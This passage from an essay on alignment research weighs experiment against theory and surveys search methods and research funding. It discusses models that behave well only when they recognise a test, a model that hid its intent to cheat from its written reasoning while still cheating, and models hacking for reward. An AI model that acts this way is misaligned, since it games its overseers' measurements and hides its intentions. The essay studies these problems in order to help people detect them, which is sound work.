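One critic replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual insight more than Carlsmith allows. The critic had found two very different figures for how quickly brain cells reabsorb a chemical signal. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures, so someone had to realise that one measurement rested on a false assumption. If an AI researcher points out such a mistake, people can easily check the claim, but they can't easily confirm a report that nothing is missing.

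Carlsmith answered that every science faces this problem, so companies that want to automate biology or physics will have strong reasons to solve it. This is plausible for omissions that eventually make a drug or product fail, but it is less helpful for a mistake about superintelligence that would stay hidden until it was too late to correct.

### Do today's models resemble the dangerous ones?

Experiments on current models are more informative if future dangerous models resemble them, and Christiano thinks they will. He wrote an essay in 2016 about what powerful AI might look like if it came from ordinary machine learning, and he considers it a good description of 2026. He expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. In his view, nothing conceptually surprising has to happen for models to go from trying to hack into the AI platform Hugging Face for a reward, as some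 have, to trying to take over a government.

This argument helps theorists as well as experimenters. If the systems will be similar, theorists can start working on them now and have less reason to wait for new kinds of failure to inspire them. Christiano uses the argument this way to justify ARC's work.

Even a similar model may behave differently once it has new options, and nobody can safely give a superintelligence the chance to take over the world to see whether it would. Carlsmith replies that people predict how others will handle new options all the time. You can be confident that a friend won't stab you before you hand him a knife, because you have seen how he behaves in other situations. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI's training may have rewarded it for looking harmless, which is probably not true of your friend. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence might interfere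 with tests of its behavior, and regards this as a crucial problem.

People also disagree about how well methods work on current models. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that most alignment work just adds training tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, recent security incidents had happened at similar rates with all companies' models, even though the companies had used different methods and spent different amounts on alignment. Christiano replied that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

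### Can anyone measure the failures that matter?

Wentworth's software executive shows how a measure can improve while the problem remains. Experimenters have since produced this effect in a language model. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. The result supports Wentworth's theory, but it also shows that researchers can study a hidden failure if they have a second way to detect it. Baker and colleagues could check the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

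Finding a second way is harder when a model recognises the test itself. In 2026 Christiano wrote that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated. He is especially worried about a model with ambitious long-term goals, because it would behave well in every test to get developers to release it. Training would then reward the model without correcting its goals.

Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't recognise the test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

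(1 − r) × m

If m is 8% and the model recognises 90% of tests, developers measure a rate of 0.8%. If a later version recognises 99%, the measured rate falls tenfold to 0.08%, although the model is no safer in use. Developers who choose between versions by this score may select for the ability to recognise tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. This shows that such awareness can affect a model's behavior and that researchers can partly measure the effect. The result supports Carlsmith's view that empirical research can help people deal with models that subvert tests. However, the researchers first had to find how the model represented this awareness, and they can't be sure they removed all of it. A more capable model might also hide such a representation.

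Carlsmith adds that a measure stays reliable longer if developers use it only to check a model and never to train it. Even then, repeatedly changing a model until a detector finds nothing creates some selection for problems the detector misses. He thinks the strength of this selection matters and that people should not assume it always hides the problem.

### Can people judge theory without experiments?

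Mathematicians can check a theorem about logical induction, but no proof can show that it will help align an AI system. To judge that, people have to rely on the kind of argument Carlsmith considers least reliable. MIRI's supporters thought agent foundations addressed the central difficulties, while one of MIRI's funders had strong reservations about the research. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano and still could not tell who was right.

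ARC's newer goal of beating random sampling is a partial solution. Anyone can compare an estimate with the network's real behaviour, so ARC could find out that its approach fails on trained networks. This test does not cover the whole plan, though. Another commenter on Christiano's essay argued that even a complete explanation of a network would not be enough to tell which of its actions serve a person's intentions, because that depends on what the person meant and on the situation. Winer would largely agree, since he says the most neglected part of ARC's work is the question of what to align a model to.

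AI could change how much theory people produce. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and in 2026 ARC was looking for someone to lead this effort. He is more doubtful about strategy and conceptual research, where he thinks AI systems may keep producing "slop" that looks good in the short term, which matches Carlsmith's division. A computer can check a formal proof and researchers can measure the accuracy of an estimate, so AI should help most with problems that theorists have already stated precisely. ARC has such problems for random networks, but nobody has yet stated a precise conjecture for its idea of detecting when a model scores well for the wrong reasons.

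### Is there enough time?

MIRI turned to policy mainly because it expected theory to take too long. Millidge's examples support that expectation, since theorists often needed decades even with plenty of evidence. MIRI's critics answer that conceptual progress can be sudden. Newton and Einstein each produced several major ideas in a single year, and most other people might have seen no progress until the work was finished, but nobody can plan on having such a year.

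Christiano thinks that if existing methods fail, people will probably have months or years to find new ones. He considers a four-year delay less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects that period to be chaotic, with most human attention going to immediate threats, so he wants some researchers to work on alternatives beforehand.

He does not think most researchers should do this. He says he underrated scientific understanding in his 2016 essay, and he now believes it should make up the large majority of alignment work. Theoretical research on new methods would be a small part, kept as a backup. In practice his position is close to Carlsmith's, although they would rely on different things if the main effort failed.

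Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He expects its work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If all of that benefit came from the 10% chance of full success, full success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk. These are one person's guesses about his own organisation, but others can check one of them fairly soon. He thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

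## Ways to search for better designs

Theorists and experimenters can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Proposed remedies include changing the search procedure and changing how researchers share results, win grants or compare designs. Computer scientists have tested the search procedures on small problems, but much less evidence comes from real research.

### Novelty search

A score can lead a search into a dead end, and one remedy is to ignore the score. Lehman and Stanley tried this with simulated robots in a maze in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copied the most successful networks with random changes.

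In ordinary runs, a network was successful if its robot finished close to the goal. However, the maze had dead ends near the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal to get around them. In runs with novelty search, a network was successful if its robot finished far from where other robots had finished:

novelty of x = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including earlier points archived because they were unusual at the time. The software checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

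| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding novelty | By rewarding closeness to the goal | By random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing networks at random. Novelty search also did better at getting a simulated robot to walk on two legs. Its robots walked 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for the distance they walked.

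Novelty search works in a closed maze because robots can finish in only a limited number of places. Once they have finished in all the easy ones, a network has to steer its robot around walls to reach a new one. With two outer walls removed, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, so the networks learned little about the maze.

Novelty search also depends on which behaviors count as different. When Lehman and Stanley treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end then counted the same as one on the right path that was equally far from the goal.

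The website Picbreeder gives another example of a misleading target. Visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked, and sometimes arrived at striking images that nobody had planned. When researchers set some of those images as targets for the site's algorithm, it failed to reproduce them.

Research is probably more like the open maze, because a field that rewarded novelty alone could endlessly produce strange designs that do not work. AI agents that had to pass a novelty check found no improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, although a similar rule led to a much safer method for reducing power seeking.

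### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites is an algorithm that still uses the score but compares each design only with similar ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with the example of designing a fast robot. The user chooses some features, such as height and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. The software fills some cells with random designs, then repeats three steps.

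1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its design.
2. Measure the new design's speed, height and weight to find which cell it belongs in.
3. Keep the new design if that cell is empty or if it is faster than the design already there.

A tall, heavy robot therefore stays in the search even if every short, light one is faster. The untuned redesign in the earlier example, with its score of 50, could also stay if it belonged in a different cell from the incumbent. Later rounds could then improve it.

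Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in eight pixels. They sorted the networks by connection cost and by how clearly they divided into modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than ordinary evolution, random sampling and a version of novelty search. Many of the best networks descended from moderately different ones, so a search that stayed near the current best design might have missed them. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

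One drawback is the number of cells. Six features with ten divisions each give a million, and much of the computation goes into designs nobody will use. The user also has to know which differences matter. If the chosen features don't capture how a redesign differs from the incumbent, the two compete for the same cell, and the redesign is discarded unless it scores higher.

### Searches run by language models

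Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes a program, software scores it, and the model tries to improve on an earlier attempt. One open-source example, OpenEvolve, combines MAP-Elites with several separate populations. Such systems are good for testing whether diversity helps, because researchers can remove one component at a time.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 set-ups using four language models on three mathematical problems. They generated more than 3.1 million candidate programs. Their greedy baseline always modified the best program so far. For each set-up, they estimated how often it would beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations of model and problem.

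The full versions of OpenEvolve ranked lowest, at about 3%. The best set-up, at 91%, was a much simpler one that modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one the other 20%. This result could easily be due to chance, because testing 30 set-ups will probably produce one that looks good. Correcting for this raised its p-value from 0.023 to 0.678, so no set-up reliably beat the greedy baseline.

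This is evidence against using elaborate methods to maintain diversity in short searches. It is weaker evidence about long searches, because each run produced between 160 and 1,600 programs, and MAP-Elites has to fill many cells before its variety can help. Gupta and colleagues also ran each set-up only five times per combination, so they could have missed modest benefits.

*LEVI* (2026) describes a system that seems to have benefited from diversity. The system keeps a varied archive, uses a small language model for most changes, and periodically asks a stronger model for a structurally different program. Gupta and colleagues report that it needed far fewer attempts than OpenEvolve. However, simple methods also beat OpenEvolve in their tests, so OpenEvolve is a weak baseline.

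Reframing the problem may help more than improving the search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, a sophisticated system, with two simple methods, spending $20 per problem on each. One simple method asked a language model for many programs and kept the best. The other also showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had worked, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems.

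On one of these problems, where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was almost 20 times as large as the one from the earlier searches. People who understood the mathematics had to rewrite the problem, because the search software treated the formulation as fixed.

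### Theory as a rough map

A theory can help a search even if it is too crude to identify the best design. In this invented example, a design has three parts, and the table gives the score of each of the eight combinations.

| Second and third parts | First part in state 0 | First part in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 01 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.70 |

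A search that starts at 000 and changes one part at a time may move to 010, which scores 0.70, and get stuck there. A researcher who trusts a theory that predicts only the averages in the bottom row would instead set the first part to 1 and tune the other two. This leads from any starting point to the best design, 101, which scores 0.90.

In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) simulated this kind of search on larger landscapes. The simulated firms had a picture of the landscape with fewer dimensions than the real one. Though crude, this picture was a powerful guide to where to start, and firms could then work out the details by trial and error. They could also adapt by switching to a different picture, but they risked losing know-how built up under the old one.

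A theory can also point to the wrong region. If the three weaker designs with the first part in state 1 each scored 0.30, the average for that column would fall to 0.45. The theory would then steer the researcher away from the best design, even though its averages were correct.

In *Mental representation and the discovery of new strategies*, Csaszar and Levinthal (2015) studied how managers should divide their effort between improving a strategy and improving their mental picture of the problem. Simulated managers did best in the long run when they balanced the two. In some conditions, a more accurate picture made their results worse.

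People seem to search this way. In a laboratory experiment in *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (Vuculescu, 2017), people looked for good combinations on a rugged landscape with a hidden structure. They made small changes and random jumps, and as they learned about the structure, they also made moves based on their own model of it.

Patent data suggest that theory helps real inventors too. A 2004 analysis of patents found that scientific knowledge was most useful to inventors combining strongly interdependent parts, which is where the NK model predicts the most local optima. The proposed explanation is that science leads inventors to useful combinations, rules out hopeless ones, and gives them a reason to continue when early results are bad. Inventors who use science may also be more skilled or better funded, so patent data alone cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the science.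 The randomised trials with start-up founders avoid that problem, but they tested training in how to form and test a theory, not the value of any particular theory.

### Slower sharing of results

Researchers can also preserve variety by sharing results more slowly. In models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, based on their own results and those of their contacts. If the first results for the new method happen to make it look worse and everyone sees them, everyone drops it, and nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

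Suppose a first trial has a 20% chance of making the better method look worse. If the whole field relies on one trial, it drops the better method 20% of the time. If two groups run independent trials, both drop it only 4% of the time. In another 32% of cases, one group drops it and uses the worse method until it hears from the other.

Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the theory until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. If the 1954 study had been less influential, more researchers might have kept working on the theory, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

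In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that limited communication helps in Zollman's model only when learning is hard because there are few scientists, small samples or a very small difference between the methods. In easier conditions, sharing more results leads to faster agreement with little loss of accuracy. Limiting communication is therefore a risky policy, because scientists rarely know in advance how hard a problem is.

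AI tools could reduce variety by giving everyone the same advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) studied this with an NK model of 100 researchers. Each researcher makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and an AI system can advise on ten of them. In each round, a researcher copies a successful neighbour, asks the AI system, or tries changing one decision within their own expertise. They keep only changes that raise their score.

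In the first version, the AI system recommended the choices of whichever researcher was currently doing best, which reduced the community's diversity by about 25% on average. Early results improved substantially, but final results improved only if the ten decisions were largely independent of the others and researchers used the system moderately. The most capable researchers, who could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, often ended up worse off than without AI because they gave up more useful exploration of their own to follow the advice.

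Recommending the choices of a random researcher from the top tenth, instead of always those of the best researcher, helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely independent. Personal advice, in which the AI system found the single change that would most improve each researcher's own work, was more reliable and helped the community in a wide range of conditions.

However, the simulated system has complete information about each researcher's work and the exact effect of each change, which no real system has. Researchers in the model also recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it. These assumptions make personal advice look better than it would be in practice. The simulation still gives a plausible reason to worry about everyone following the same recommendations, and a similar loss of variety occurred in the jailbreak experiments with AI agents.

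### Grants that tolerate failure

A scientist who must show results within three years has good reason to avoid a redesign that will look bad for the first two. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested whether a more patient funder gets different research. They studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. They compared them with other biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. This second group relied mainly on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which are usually shorter and tied to a particular project.

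HHMI's researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. You would expect more successes and more failures if the researchers were taking larger risks.

The main difficulty is that HHMI picks scientists it expects to do exceptionally well. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to have similar records before the awards, but could not adjust for promise that HHMI's judges saw and the records did not show. HHMI's support also brings more money and prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. The results are consistent with the case for patient grants, but the true effect of patience could be much smaller than 96%.

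### Judging papers by their ideas

Publishing rules can also discourage redesigns. *Position*, the 2026 critique of benchmarks, proposes that reviewers judge machine learning papers by their ideas. An author would state how a system should work, use that idea to predict a visible pattern, or "signature", and design an experiment to look for it. A new design could then be worth publishing before it outperformed the existing one.

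Its main example is a hypothetical, simplified analysis of attention which suggests that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. If so, the similarity between prompt and answer should rise with the prompt's length. A researcher could test this on a few older models with prompts of 10 to 200 words or word parts, using a recurrent network as a control that should not show the pattern. A reviewer could not reject the resulting paper merely because it left out the newest models.

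One objection is that authors can adjust a custom experiment until it supports their claim, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. *Position* answers that controls and clearly stated predictions can make custom experiments just as rigorous. That would require authors to commit to their predictions before seeing the results, and reviewers to check that they did. No conference has tested whether the proposed rules would lead to better designs.

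Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, argues that conferences also reward too narrow a kind of novelty. An author can change the task, the data or the algorithm, but mostly new algorithms are rewarded. Woods suggests that conferences should also accept careful comparisons of known methods and studies of how those methods behave on new data. Patel and Han's later work on language models supports this concern, finding that better data had contributed more than better model designs.

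### Comparing a new design fairly

A team that wants to give a redesign a fair chance can set aside a tuning budget for it before making any comparison. A few rounds of tuning can also show where the scores are heading. If each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, three scores are enough to estimate the ceiling:

ceiling ≈ s₂ + (s₂ − s₁)² / [(s₁ − s₀) − (s₂ − s₁)]

The promising newcomer in the invented example scored 50, 70 and 80, which gives an estimated ceiling of 80 + 10²/(20 − 10), or 90. The bad one scored 50, 62.5 and 68.75, which gives 75. These estimates are very sensitive to noise. If the bad newcomer's last score were two points too high, its estimated ceiling would be about 87, and the team would waste more effort on it. Real improvement also rarely follows such a regular pattern, so the team should use the estimate to decide whether to keep tuning, not as a final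 score.

Gupta and colleagues tested a way to divide a limited budget among several candidates. Instead of completing five runs, they started 12 runs with various set-ups. They kept the best five after a quarter of the usual length, the best two at the halfway point, and the best one at three-quarters. This used the same amount of computation:

12 × ¼ + 5 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 5 full runs

The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the greedy baseline and 84.54% for five randomly chosen set-ups run to the end. The gain is small and comes from relying on early scores, which can be poor predictors of final scores. After a tenth of a run, the rank correlation between early and final scores ranged from 0 to 0.47. Halfway through, it was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations.

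Stopping runs too early can hurt results. When a small model had to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible, the greedy baseline scored 56%, while starting 17 runs and keeping one at the quarter mark scored 45%. Making the first cut later would keep more of the runs that improve slowly at first, but leave less computation for trying other designs.

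Both methods in a comparison also need the same outside help. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the problem of packing circles into a square. With the default prompt, which contains expert hints, all three runs found the best result reported for ShinkaEvolve. With a plain prompt, only one did. If only the new method gets hints, the comparison partly measures the effect of the hints.

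Designs also need repeated tests, because a design can score well by chance. In another experiment, search methods designed ways of combining several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The researchers first scored each design by running it on the problems three times, which was too few. The methods picked designs that had scored well by chance, and all of these did worse on new problems than a majority vote among the model's answers.

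Finally, a team can test both designs at several sizes. Scaling curves for language models show that the design that does better in one small test can do worse at larger sizes. If the new design is behind but closing the gap as size increases, the team has a reason to run a larger test. Testing at several sizes takes more compute than a single test, and a curve fitted to small models may still be wrong about much larger ones.

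### What alignment funders have tried

Some alignment funders have tried to bring in new approaches instead of expanding existing ones. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran Refine, a three-month programme for people with unusual ideas about alignment to develop their own research directions. Only a handful of people took part and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the programme changed what they did afterwards.

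In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a larger redesign effort, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million to develop AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety. The plan requires a model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a way to check that an AI system's proposed actions satisfy that statement. Researchers can check a proof, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the world and how well the statement captures what people want.

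The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with £15 million, spreads its money more widely. It offers grants and computing power and invites researchers from fields such as economics, cognitive science and theoretical computer science. This fits Kidd's view that most of alignment's largest new ideas have come from other fields.

Nobody has measured whether any of these three schemes produced better ideas than ordinary grants would have. Counting papers or projects would not show this, because the same researchers might have done similar work with other money. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among applicants it rates about equally, then tracking both the funded and the rejected. This would avoid the selection problem in the HHMI study. It would still take years, and the funder would need a way to recognise good alignment ideas before anyone could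 test them on the systems they were meant for.
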